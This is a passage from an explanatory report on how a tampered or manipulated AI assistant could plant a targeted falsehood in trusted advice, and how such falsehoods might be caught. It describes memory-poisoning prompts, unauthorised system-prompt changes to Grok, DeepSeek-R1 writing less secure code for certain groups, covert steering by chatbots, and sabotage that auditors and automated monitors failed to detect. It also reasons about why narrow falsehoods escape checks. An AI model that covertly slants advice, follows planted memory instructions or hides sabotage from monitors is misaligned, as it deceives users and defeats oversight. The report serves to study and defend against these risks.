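Clumsy manipulation can make people more suspicious without influencing them more. In Sabour and colleagues' purchase scenarios, 29% of people mentioned signs of a hidden motive when their assistant had the list of psychological strategies, compared with 13% when it had only a hidden goal. Nobody asked them about motives, so others may have had doubts they didn't mention.

Users of the covertly political chatbot trusted it as much as other users trusted theirs and used it about as often, but they were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. That might deter a company that wants to keep its customers from covert manipulation, but it wouldn't deter an outsider who had corrupted the company's assistant.

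An assistant might avoid the trade-off altogether by simply giving a false figure. People seem to notice when an assistant is pushing them towards something, but an assistant that lists a false exit fee of 1% in a neutral comparison table isn't openly pushing them. The finding that people couldn't tell when a partner's claims were inaccurate also suggests this could work. None of these experiments tested it directly, though, because their assistants nearly always argued for a position or promoted an option.

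### How close this comes to the treasurer's case

The treasurer's question has most of the features that made covert influence effective. She raised the subject herself, wanted an answer, had no idea what the fee should be and acted soon afterwards. The political chatbot had to work its subject into conversations about other things, whereas a dishonest fund manager only has to wait until someone asks about fund managers.

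According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, requests for advice on how to vote made up about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, too few to move an electorate very far. Rarity is a much smaller problem for an attacker who wants to influence investments. If questions about where to invest a charity's reserves were equally rare, an assistant that had ten million conversations a day would still receive 1,000 such questions, and a fund manager could profit from manipulating the answers to a handful.

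On the other hand, most of these experiments removed the treasurer's best protection, the ability to look things up. The researchers banned quiz takers from searching the web and asked book buyers not to, and the funds, supplements and fitness trackers didn't exist. Participants also had little at stake. The treasurer had a real contract containing the real fee, and some people in her position would have read it. The experiments therefore show what happens when a false or slanted answer goes unchecked, but they can't show how often people would fail to check it.

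The experiments also show very little about trust built up over time, because nearly all the participants used the assistant for the first time that day. The political experiment is the main exception, but participants' average trust in the service rose only from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale during the four practice weeks. Those who trusted it moved by 0.060 standard deviations and the others by 0.021, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

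*Tailored to you* (2026), another Google DeepMind study, had 992 people ask an AI model for advice every day for five days. How they dealt with the model changed in several ways, mainly because of repeated use and not because the model had personal information about them. Familiarity may therefore have an effect of its own, but the study lasted only five days and didn't test manipulation. The students who faced a false answer after a run of correct ones had talked with their advisor only four times. No experiment appears to have let people rely on an accurate assistant for months and then had it lie to them once about something important.

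## Recorded incidents and historical precedents

People have spent years being accurate so that others would believe a single lie. British intelligence did this before the Normandy landings of 1944, and an unknown programmer did something similar before planting a backdoor in widely used software in 2024. The documented cases involving AI assistants are smaller, and some were probably accidents.

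### Garbo

Juan Pujol was a Spaniard who loathed Nazism. When the British rebuffed his offers to spy for them in 1941, he got German intelligence to recruit him instead. He then settled in Lisbon and used a guidebook to England to invent reports, which he sent to the Germans as if from London. The British brought him to London in 1942, and MI5, their security service, ran him as a double agent codenamed Garbo.

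According to MI5's *Agent GARBO*, Pujol and his case officer, Tomás Harris, invented 27 sub-agents and wrote the Germans 315 letters averaging 2,000 words each. MI5 wanted the Germans to trust Pujol enough that it could use him for military deception. To earn that trust, it had to send them some true reports, which could have led to Allied deaths. In November 1942, one of the imaginary agents reported a convoy leaving Scotland in Mediterranean camouflage, a real clue to the coming landings in North Africa. The letter was postmarked well before the landings, but MI5 had timed it to arrive too late to be useful. The Germans replied that Pujol's last reports had been "magnificent".

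MI5 planned another true warning for D-Day. Garbo told the Germans to expect an urgent message at 3 a.m. on 6 June 1944, in which he would report that the invasion force was about to sail. The German radio operator missed the appointment, and the Germans trusted Garbo more for having tried.

He told the important lie on 9 June, when he reported that Normandy was a diversion and that a fictitious army group in south-east England would make the main attack at the Pas de Calais. The day before, according to Thames & Hudson's *GARBO*, the German High Command had authorised a panzer division and the Fifteenth Army to move to Normandy. MI5 says the Germans instead kept two armoured and 19 infantry divisions in the Pas de Calais throughout July and August. In late July they told Garbo that Hitler had awarded him the Iron Cross.

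Letters from his German handlers show that they scrutinized him less over time. In 1942 they insisted that he obtain verified information and leave out his own opinions. By 1944 they let him decide which of their questions to pass on to his agents, because he knew the agents better than they did.

It is harder to say how much Garbo's record contributed to the result. Hitler had long thought the Pas de Calais was the most likely landing place, so the lie confirmed what the Germans already believed. They also had almost no independent way to check it, because the British controlled Germany's other spies in Britain too. MI5 quotes J. C. Masterman, an Oxford historian who worked on the double agents, as writing that "we actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country".

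Much of his record was fiction, and some of it contained mistakes that anyone who knew Britain would have caught, such as a claim that men in Glasgow would do anything for a litre of wine. It looked good mainly because nobody had checked most of it and nothing had visibly gone wrong, as with the treasurer's assistant.

MI5 behaved much like the enemy in Sobel's theory, who tells the truth until a lie is worth more. But MI5 had to find truths that the Germans couldn't use. Someone who corrupts a commercial assistant has an easier task, because correct answers about tax rules don't hurt the attacker.

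### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a free file-compression program that many versions of the Linux operating system include. Its maintainer, Lasse Collin, worked on it as an unpaid hobby. Someone using the name "Jia Tan" sent a small, harmless improvement in October 2021, according to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). Jia Tan then sent more improvements, which still look fine in hindsight.

In the spring of 2022, other people began to complain by email that Collin was too slow and should hand over the project. These people were probably fake, since many of their email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet. By the end of that year Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 published their first release of the program.

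The attack began in February 2024. Jia Tan hid the backdoor in the program's test files, which aren't readable as code and which reviewers had little reason to open. The script that activated it was in the release package but not in the public source code. On some Linux systems, the backdoor let the attacker run any command by sending a hidden signal at the start of a remote login. Everyone else's logins worked as usual, much as the sleeper models built in laboratories behave normally without their trigger.

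The backdoor's side effects led to its discovery. In early March, a tool that checks for memory errors began reporting problems, and Jia Tan published a misleading fix and then a corrected backdoor. On 28 March the programmer Andres Freund, who had noticed remote logins using too much processing power, traced the cause to XZ. By then, the first backdoored version had been out for nearly five weeks and had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, two major Linux distributions. The timeline lists no break-in that used the backdoor.

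Jia Tan's record made people less watchful, and it also gave Jia Tan the power to publish code without anyone's approval. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is a user who switches off permission requests after the agent has done months of good work. But the record may not have been enough by itself. Collin was short of time and in poor health, strangers were pressing him to give up control, and Jia Tan was the one offering to help.

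Freund's discovery is only mildly reassuring about AI assistants. A backdoor is software, and running it can slow a computer down or cause errors, but a false exit fee in a paragraph of advice has no such side effects.

The timeline describes XZ as apparently the first serious known attack of its kind on widely used open-source software. A great many volunteers earn trust by doing useful work for years, so as far as anyone knows, nearly all of them are acting honestly.

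### Recommendations planted in an assistant's memory

Many AI assistants now remember facts and preferences from one conversation to the next. Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to write to that memory without the user's knowledge. A website offers a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the site as a trusted source. If the assistant complies, the instruction can influence its answers weeks later.

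Microsoft's researchers looked at 60 days of AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, all of them real businesses, not criminals. One prompt asked assistants to remember a financial blog as the go-to source on cryptocurrency and finance. Others promoted health services, and one came from a security company. Free tools create the buttons automatically, and their makers market them as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs" (SEO means making a website rank higher in search results).

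This is the closest recorded AI case to the treasurer's. Anyone with a website can try it without access to the model or the company that runs it. The change affects only people who clicked, and it matters mainly when they ask about the website owner's line of business. It is also deliberate, although a marketing department that installed a plugin may have considered it advertising.

However, Microsoft counted only attempts. It doesn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the instruction or whether any recommendation changed. The prompts worked better on some assistants than others, and in several cases researchers could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. Microsoft's examples of harm are all hypothetical, including the story of a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud provider after clicking such a button. The company also sells security software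 that can search for these links, so it has some interest in the problem looking serious.

Most of the prompts that Microsoft published are instructions to treat a source as authoritative, and the most aggressive one inserts a paragraph of marketing copy. None plants a false figure. Such prompts might be enough to get a fund manager recommended, but they wouldn't make the assistant report a 5% exit fee as 1%.

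Users can catch this kind of manipulation if they think to look. The full prompt is in the link, and most assistants let people view and delete stored memories. Microsoft acknowledged in *Guarding AI memory* (2026), published four months later, that memory makes assistants more useful but also gives attackers more to target.

### Three changes to Grok

Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, also replies publicly to posts on Musk's social network, X. Three times in 2025, people noticed something other than the user's question influencing its answers. Two of these cases involved changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company adds to every conversation.

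| | February | May | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Grok did | Ignored sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation | Brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa | Looked up Musk's views before giving an opinion |
| Cause, according to xAI | An employee changed the prompt without asking | Someone made an unauthorised change to the prompt | The model's own reasoning |
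| Questions affected | Those about misinformation | Many unrelated ones | Some on contested subjects |
| What gave it away | Users read the prompt | Grok's public replies | Users read its displayed reasoning |

The February change was narrow and deliberate. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quotes xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin as saying that the employee who made it thought it would help and that Musk was not involved. The instruction didn't work very well. In an archived conversation described by Euronews (2025), Grok disclosed it and still named Musk as a "notable contender" for the biggest spreader of disinformation on X. xAI removed the instruction after users complained, and Euronews confirmed that Grok then answered "Elon Musk" without hedging.

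In May, the change was noticeable because it affected unrelated questions, including one from a baseball podcast about a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). The episode lasted a few hours. xAI said that someone had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company as admitting that this person had bypassed its review process. xAI promised extra checks and began publishing Grok's prompts. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI didn't say what had happened to the staff responsible. If the instruction had affected only questions about South Africa, many readers would probably have taken the replies for an ordinary bias or mistake.

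The July behaviour was more selective, but the evidence suggests nobody planned it. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, asked Grok 4 for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reports another user's test of a question on the conflict, in which 54 of Grok's 64 citations concerned Musk's views. The Decoder describes similar searches for questions about abortion and immigration, but not for one about the best type of mango.

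Willison got Grok to repeat its system prompt, which didn't mention Musk and told Grok to look for sources representing all sides. When he changed the question from whom "you" support to whom "one" should support, Grok searched more broadly and produced a long comparison of the arguments. He guessed that Grok could identify Musk as xAI's owner and looked up his opinion when asked for its own. xAI later gave much the same explanation and added an instruction that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis".

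The pattern wasn't consistent either. Another user asked Willison's question and saw Grok search for its own past statements instead, then answer "Palestine". Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, written after the May incident, points out that Grok had often contradicted Musk on subjects such as immigration. This makes a general, hidden loyalty to Musk less likely, but doesn't rule out one limited to a few subjects.

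No one seems to have measured whether any of the three changes altered what users believed or did. The changes were also easier than usual to notice, because xAI let users read the prompt and some of the model's reasoning. If someone had trained a preference into the model instead, it would not have appeared in the prompt.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive customers

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne imagined a coding assistant that writes bugs only for American software projects. The American security company CrowdStrike found behavior faintly resembling this in DeepSeek-R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), CrowdStrike's researchers gave the model 50 programming tasks and changed only who the code was for. They ran each task five times with each of 121 versions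 of that detail, for a total of 30,250 requests. Another AI model assessed whether the code was secure, and in a sample of 85 responses, its assessment of which code was vulnerable matched a human's 91% of the time.

At baseline, 19% of R1's code was vulnerable. Lawfare gives 16% for a Western model in the same test, so R1's baseline was not unusually bad. The figure rose to 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. This is an increase of about eight percentage points, or 43% in relative terms, which CrowdStrike describes as "almost 50%".

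The Tibet result alone looks like fairly weak evidence. Each version of the detail produced 250 responses, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. Among 121 versions, a gap of that size could occur by chance. Stronger evidence comes from CrowdStrike's broader finding that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs or the banned religious movement Falun Gong made the code significantly less secure. The judge's mistakes are unlikely to explain this, since random mistakes would normally shrink a measured difference rather than create one.

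CrowdStrike also asked R1 to build a website for a Uyghur group. The site looked complete, with a sign-up form and an administrators' page, but anyone could open that page without logging in. The researchers repeated the request, and every version had severe flaws. When they asked for a football fan club's website instead, the flaws were less serious.

CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code on purpose. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training the model to comply may have taught it to associate these groups with bad things. That association could then have affected the quality of its code, a side effect researchers call emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to be sure.

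R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, which Western models almost always accepted. Sometimes it planned the whole program in its reasoning and then declined. Because this happened in the raw model, without the filters of DeepSeek's app, CrowdStrike concludes that the refusals come from training. The refusals, which were obvious to users, therefore look more deliberate than the hidden drop in quality, which was probably an accident.

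An accident of this kind can still harm the people it affects, and they would struggle to detect it. They would need roughly 400 programs written with the sensitive detail and 400 without it to reliably distinguish a 27.2% rate of vulnerable code from a 19% rate. But nearly a fifth of R1's ordinary code was vulnerable, so its users already had a strong reason to check it. CrowdStrike tested the model in-house and reports no case of anyone using the flaws to break into a real system.

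### Which cases get noticed

These cases show that people exploit trust built up by a good record, and that companies secretly try to influence assistants' recommendations. They are very weak evidence of how often either happens, because only cases that someone notices can be recorded.

Suppose ten broad changes and 100 narrow ones happen in a year, and people notice 90% of the broad ones but only 2% of the narrow ones. The public record would then contain nine broad changes and two narrow ones, although narrow changes were ten times as common. These numbers are invented, but the real record probably also underrepresents narrow changes.

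The delays in the real cases fit this pattern. Users noticed Grok's talk of South Africa within hours. The XZ backdoor went unnoticed for nearly five weeks, and CrowdStrike published its findings ten months after R1's release. The Germans never found out about Garbo during the war. The public knows the story because Pujol published his memoirs in 1985 and MI5 released its files on him in 1999. A company or intelligence agency that had corrupted an AI assistant might never have a reason to reveal it.

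The record also depends on where people look. Musk's critics and admirers watch Grok closely. CrowdStrike chose political subjects partly because it could guess which ones might matter, and it acknowledges that this made the bias easier to prove. Microsoft searched links in email, so it would have missed a button that people only clicked on a website. Bias towards a particular fund manager could more easily go unnoticed, because nobody has an equally good reason to look for it.

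Errors can inflate the record too. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an AI incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, puts the number of companies involved at over 50, but Microsoft had counted 50 prompts from 31 companies. A total based on such entries would overstate the problem, and it would not separate attempts from successes or accidents from deliberate manipulation.

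None of the AI cases has a confirmed victim, which is some evidence against frequent and obvious harm but weak evidence about rare, targeted manipulation. If the treasurer eventually discovered the real exit fee, anyone who recorded the incident would most likely call it an ordinary AI mistake.

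## Trials of measures that keep people checking

A targeted falsehood that succeeds may never be discovered, so the best time to stop it is when the user first reads it. Researchers have tried to make people check more by planting faults for them to find, changing what they look for, slowing them down and warning them. Most of these trials count how many ordinary mistakes people catch, whereas an attacker would choose falsehoods that get past whichever measure is in place.

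### Fake threats in real luggage

Baggage screeners almost never see a bomb, so many airports show them fake ones. Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. When the screener presses a button to report a threat, the screen immediately shows whether it was a fake. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it. Airports typically do this to between 1% and 4% of bags, according to *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025).

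One study covers four years at a European airport, where 728 screeners saw 1.2 million fake threats. It compares their scores on the fakes with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners caught 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they caught of the fakes. Those who spotted more fakes also did better in the covert tests, so the fakes do measure a real skill.

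This doesn't prove that seeing fakes makes screeners better. Becker and colleagues, the psychologists who planted extra targets in laboratory searches, cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system compared with airports that hadn't. But the performance data are classified, so this is hard to confirm.

Becker and colleagues' own experiments are easier to interpret. In one, 81 students looked for a T or an O among Ls and Qs, and each target appeared in 10% of displays. They found 68.7% of targets in an ordinary session and 74.4% when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a target. False alarms did not increase. The extra displays appear to have worked by making targets seem more common. However, they made up a quarter of all displays, a far higher rate than airports use.

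In another experiment, some students saw only one of the two letters as a planted target. They got better at finding that letter but not the other. Someone who knew which kinds of threat an airport plants could therefore bring a different kind.

A smuggler could also hide an item where it is hard to find. In Buser and colleagues' statistical model, an average screener at one checkpoint would catch a gun in about 82% of the simplest covert tests but only about 35% of the hardest. Airport staff reviewed the difficulty of each test after they knew the result, which may have exaggerated the gap.

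Some fakes are too easy to spot because they look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) found in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that about one in six did, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. The effect on scores was small. They estimate that screeners at the airport would have missed 12.8% of fakes instead of 11.7% if the badly aligned ones had been left out.

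### Planting errors in an assistant's answers

An AI company could do something similar by occasionally planting a false answer and then correcting it. If a user asks 10,000 questions a year and the assistant is 99.9% reliable, about 10 answers will be false anyway. Planting errors in 2.9% of answers, the rate at the airport in Buser and colleagues' study, would add 290. The treasurer, who asks thirty questions a day, would get nearly one planted error a day.

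Suppose that this persuades the user to check half of all answers instead of a tenth, and that a check always finds any error in the answer. The company corrects every planted error the user misses, but one correction in 20 comes too late.

| | No planted errors | 290 planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Answers checked | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Ordinary errors missed | 9 | 5 |
| Planted errors missed and corrected too late | 0 | 7 |
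| Chance that a corrupted answer gets through | 90% | 50% |

The user now acts on 12 of these false answers a year instead of nine. To avoid that increase, at least 97% of corrections would have to arrive in time.

At $2 a check, the extra checking costs $8,000 a year, while the three extra errors cost $150 at $50 each. If the user receives one corrupted answer a year, planting errors is worthwhile only if that answer would cost more than about $20,000. The false exit fee would cost the charity that much if its reserves were $500,000.

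Planted errors are harder to correct in time with an assistant than in airport screening. An airport can reveal a fake as soon as the screener gives a verdict on the bag, but the treasurer gives no verdict on an answer and might sign a contract or forward a figure to her trustees within minutes of reading it. A cautious company would therefore keep planted errors out of medical, legal and financial answers. Attackers would favour those same answers, though, and Becker and colleagues' results suggest that practice on other kinds of error might not help users catch errors in them.

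Planted errors could even help an attacker. Buser and colleagues warn that once screeners learn that a bag contains no fake, they may wrongly assume it is safe. Similarly, a user who questions a real lie and learns that it wasn't planted might assume it is true. A company caught in a lie could also claim that the lie was a test, unless an outsider already held a list of the planted errors.

No trial appears to have tested whether planted errors make users better at catching an assistant's rare real ones. Shaw and Nave found that people rejected more wrong answers when they were given immediate feedback and pay, which is some reason to think planted errors could work.

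The nearest trial, reported in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), took place in classrooms. Students designed their own chatbots, and researchers secretly made some of the replies wrong while keeping them fluent and in the same style. The wrong replies appeared when an AI model gave a student's design a low rating for clarity, specificity or coherence, and stopped when the design improved. This guaranteed that students would meet some errors, but they could get rid of them by writing better instructions, without ever learning to check a plausible answer.

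### Picking the most suspicious item

Another approach changes the question people answer as they search. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* reports three experiments, with 41, 40 and 44 adults. When asked whether a target was present, participants missed a disproportionate share of rare targets, as usual. When participants instead had to pick the item most like the target in every display, whether or not it contained a target, Taylor and colleagues no longer detected this low-prevalence effect.

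Experiments of this size could miss a small remaining effect, but the improvement was large and required no training. In practice, though, a screener who picks the most bomb-like object in every bag still has to decide which bags to open.

When Gillies and Kosovicheva, in *Reducing The Low Prevalence Effect*, also asked people whether the item they had picked really was a target, the low-prevalence effect came back. They found the same pattern with road videos. People could point to the most hazardous spot however rare hazards were, but they were less likely to say they would need to respond when hazards were rare.

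A user of an assistant could pick the claim in each answer that most needs checking and look it up. Nobody appears to have tried this with text. The final decision might be easier than in these experiments, since comparing a fee of 1% with the 5% in a contract takes less judgement than telling a T from a very similar shape.

Choosing which claim to check would be harder, because a false exit fee looks just like a true one. The user would do better to pick the claim that would do the most harm if it were wrong, but an attacker could respond by putting the falsehood in a claim that seems minor. Checking one claim per answer, at two minutes a check, would also take the treasurer an hour a day.

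### Making people stop and think

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can accept advice. Doctors and pilots have long used such steps. A doctor might, for example, consider a second diagnosis before settling on the first. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested these steps on people making decisions about nutrition with an AI whose suggestions were sometimes wrong. In one version, people had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's. In others, they did not see its suggestion straight away.

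These steps reduced reliance on the AI's wrong suggestions more than explanations of its reasoning did. But people often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome, and people who enjoy thinking hard benefited most. If a company lets its customers choose, they may therefore pick the versions that protect them least.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias that came from AI recommendations. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research suggesting that forcing steps, in this case making people read first, highlight text or formulate their own view, can make automation bias worse.

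In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts for five office tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted mistake, such as a missing step. One group answered questions about what the steps in each plan assumed. Another picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

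People who considered assumptions accepted faulty plans least often, and people who considered changes accepted them most often. But neither group differed significantly from people who did no exercise, so the trial doesn't establish that either exercise reduced overreliance.

A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, linked the questions about assumptions to less accurate reviews than no exercise. It also reversed the earlier finding about which tasks people got right most often, so the researchers may have coded accuracy backwards in that analysis. People rated doing both exercises as the most helpful, although it did not produce the best results.

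Forcing people to think helps only if they know something relevant. If the treasurer had to estimate the exit fee before seeing the assistant's figure, she could only guess. A step that made her open the fee schedule would work much better, as long as she read the right line.

### Warnings, sources and highlighting

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested warnings against a chatbot that tried to steer people. The 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation. The chatbot had instructions to use a manipulative tactic, such as flattery or favouring a brand, in 10 of its 28 turns. At one point it warmly recommended a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative.

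A separate AI model monitored some participants' conversations. When it detected manipulation, a cartoon dog barked and a message prompted the user to reflect.

| | Manipulative suggestions that people followed |
|---|---|
| No warning | 71.7% |
| Warning that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the warning that people could dismiss made a significant difference; the warning that required a reply and the advance briefing on manipulative tactics did not. The groups, of about 30 people each, were too small to show that requiring a reply is worse than allowing dismissal, but there was no sign that the extra effort of replying helped.

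Even with the better warning, people followed more than half of the manipulative suggestions, and across the whole experiment 80% of participants never reported a manipulative message. Manipulation was also common in this experiment, unlike in the treasurer's case. The monitor could detect unbalanced language, but its only input was the conversation, so it couldn't have detected the 5% figure in a contract.

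Most assistants give much vaguer warnings. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research on how people deal with AI mistakes and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, warning medical students that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how they took its diagnostic advice.

Warnings have done no better in visual search. Celani and Guevara Pinto (2024), in *Manipulating Processing Biases to Mitigate the Low Prevalence Effect*, cite an experiment in which telling people about the low-prevalence effect did not eliminate it. The researchers instead primed people to focus on details. This led people to look at more items but did not shrink the effect.

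More specific help works better against ordinary errors. Blanchard and colleagues report that people caught more errors when they were given a description of where an AI system tends to fail. People relied less on wrong answers when the answers linked to sources, whereas explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. Highlighting the low-confidence parts of a model's answer also changed what people did.

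Highlighting would probably not expose a planted falsehood, because an attacker can make the model confident about it. A description of known weaknesses would not include one that the attacker had created. A link to the fund's own fee schedule is more promising, since it makes checking easier and leads to a document outside the assistant's control. But a corrupted assistant could link to a different page that repeats the false figure, so the user would have to know which document is authoritative.

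People may also stop noticing any measure they see every day. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite security research in which people got used to repeated warnings, but more slowly when the warnings' appearance varied. *Who Does What?* mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians. In Anthropic's test of coding agents, testers blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands after 50 or more requests.

The trials of forcing steps and warnings were too short to measure this. Ghosh and colleagues' sessions lasted about an hour, and participants in Poonsiriwong and colleagues' trial had 28 exchanges with the chatbot, about as many as the treasurer has in a day.

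### Checking only costly or irreversible decisions

A rule that requires few checks can avoid much of this fatigue. For example, a charity could require someone to open the original document before the charity pays more than $10,000 or signs anything it can't easily cancel. Under that rule, the treasurer would have had to read the fee schedule even though nothing about the assistant's answer made her suspicious.

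It is unclear how much more carefully people check important answers than other answers when there is no such rule. According to *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025), what people think is at stake influences how much they rely on AI. But Blanchard and colleagues found no study that compared higher-risk and lower-risk subjects in the same experiment.

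A rule that covers 90% of the money at risk prevents about 90% of the loss from ordinary errors, assuming that the checks work and errors are equally common everywhere. An attacker who knows the rule can aim entirely at the other 10%. The rule still limits the damage, because someone who wants to steal $100,000 through decisions worth less than $10,000 each has to succeed more than ten times and risks exposure each time. Random checks on smaller decisions would increase that risk.

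The rule fails when nobody can tell what is at stake, as with a spreadsheet formula that turns out to matter months later. A check on the final decision would have to trace every important figure back to its source, including through the formula.

Checking the chosen option also doesn't reveal the ones the assistant left out. The fee schedule would show the treasurer that the exit fee was 5%, but not that a third firm charged none. She would need to search for other firms without the assistant's help to find that out.

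### Keeping an assistant less reliable

If people become more careful after they see an assistant fail, its maker could deliberately leave some mistakes in. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) gave 577 participants an AI that made mistakes in 10%, 30% or 50% of diagram-drawing tasks. The more errors people saw, the less they used it. Errors on easy tasks did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones.

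This is only partly encouraging, because people who use an assistant less don't necessarily check it more. Those who abandon it also lose its correct answers. Even the lowest error rate in the experiment was 100 times that of an assistant that is right 99.9% of the time, so the results don't show how people would respond to a few extra mistakes a month.

The main drawback of leaving in ordinary errors to keep users careful is that users miss some of them. In the example at the start, users checked a 98% reliable assistant much more carefully than a 99.9% reliable one, but they still missed 60 errors a year instead of nine. Ordinary errors also make it easier for an attacker to pass off manipulation as a mistake. Planted errors are a less harmful way to encourage the same caution, because the company knows where they are and can correct them.

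### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to disregard or override a system's output, and to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on that output.

The article adds a rule based on stakes for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A second person may help less than expected, since automation bias also occurs in teams.

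Article 14 of the Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers have since moved to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 does not prescribe forced delays or planted errors, and the experiments give little reason to think awareness alone will make people check. Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions did not prevent automation bias. In Poonsiriwong and colleagues' experiment, warnings changed people's choices but did not increase their reported awareness of manipulation. Article 14 also applies only to high-risk systems, so it would probably not cover a general assistant that a treasurer asks to compare two fund managers.

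## Checks that do not depend on the user's attention

Users tend to stop checking an assistant's answers, so it makes sense to have something or someone else check for them. A program can read every answer, a second assistant can take the same question, an auditor can review old answers, and a developer can guard the model against tampering. None of these checks requires the user to suspect anything. But each can catch a falsehood only if the evidence is somewhere the check covers.

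### A checker that doesn't tire

A program that classifies each command separately does the same calculation on the thousandth command as on the first, even after a long run of harmless ones. It also has no other work to do. In the test of coding agents described earlier, Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of dangerous commands, while human testers blocked 13.6%.

Those commands were visibly dangerous, but the treasurer could not detect the false exit fee however carefully she read the answer she received. A program with access to the fund's contract could check the fee against it every time, and that consistency would be very useful. Without the contract, the program would have no more information than she does for judging whether the fee is real.

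In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested a case where the evidence was available but hard to find. A researcher carried out ten AI safety projects honestly, then repeated them while secretly trying to reach wrong conclusions, which produced 10 honest records and 12 sabotaged ones. Human auditors had 90 minutes for each record and could use AI and run their own experiments.

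The human auditors did little better than chance. An audit of a sabotaged record expressed more suspicion than an audit of an honest one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 74% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached 73%, although neither could run experiments. With only ten projects, the models' lead over people could be due to chance. The auditors knew that each record had a 50% chance of being sabotaged. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if only 1% of projects had been sabotaged, about 1.6% of the human auditors' accusations would be right.

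A machine's mistakes also tend to repeat. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) examined their own company's automated judge, which reviewed an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch of conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, and the system flagged none of them. The judge had often detected problems, and in a later set it wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. But its scoring form had no category for problems such as a wrong item in the cart, and the software that decided whether a conversation passed ignored the scores.

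Unlike a tired person, who misses different things on different days, a program with a gap like this misses the same kind of problem every time, so an attacker who finds the gap can keep using it.

### Asking a second model

A user can put the same question to two assistants and investigate when they disagree. This catches an error unless both models make the same one. Suppose each model is wrong once in 1,000 answers, and the user asks 10,000 questions a year. If the models' errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on the same question about once in 100 years. If the second model repeats the first one's error 60% of the time, they will share about six errors a year.

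| | Unrelated errors | Second model repeats 60% of the first one's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Shared errors that nobody notices | 0.01 | 6 |
| Disagreements that prompt a check | 20 | 8 |

Shared errors are therefore a double problem, because more falsehoods get through and there are fewer disagreements to warn the user.

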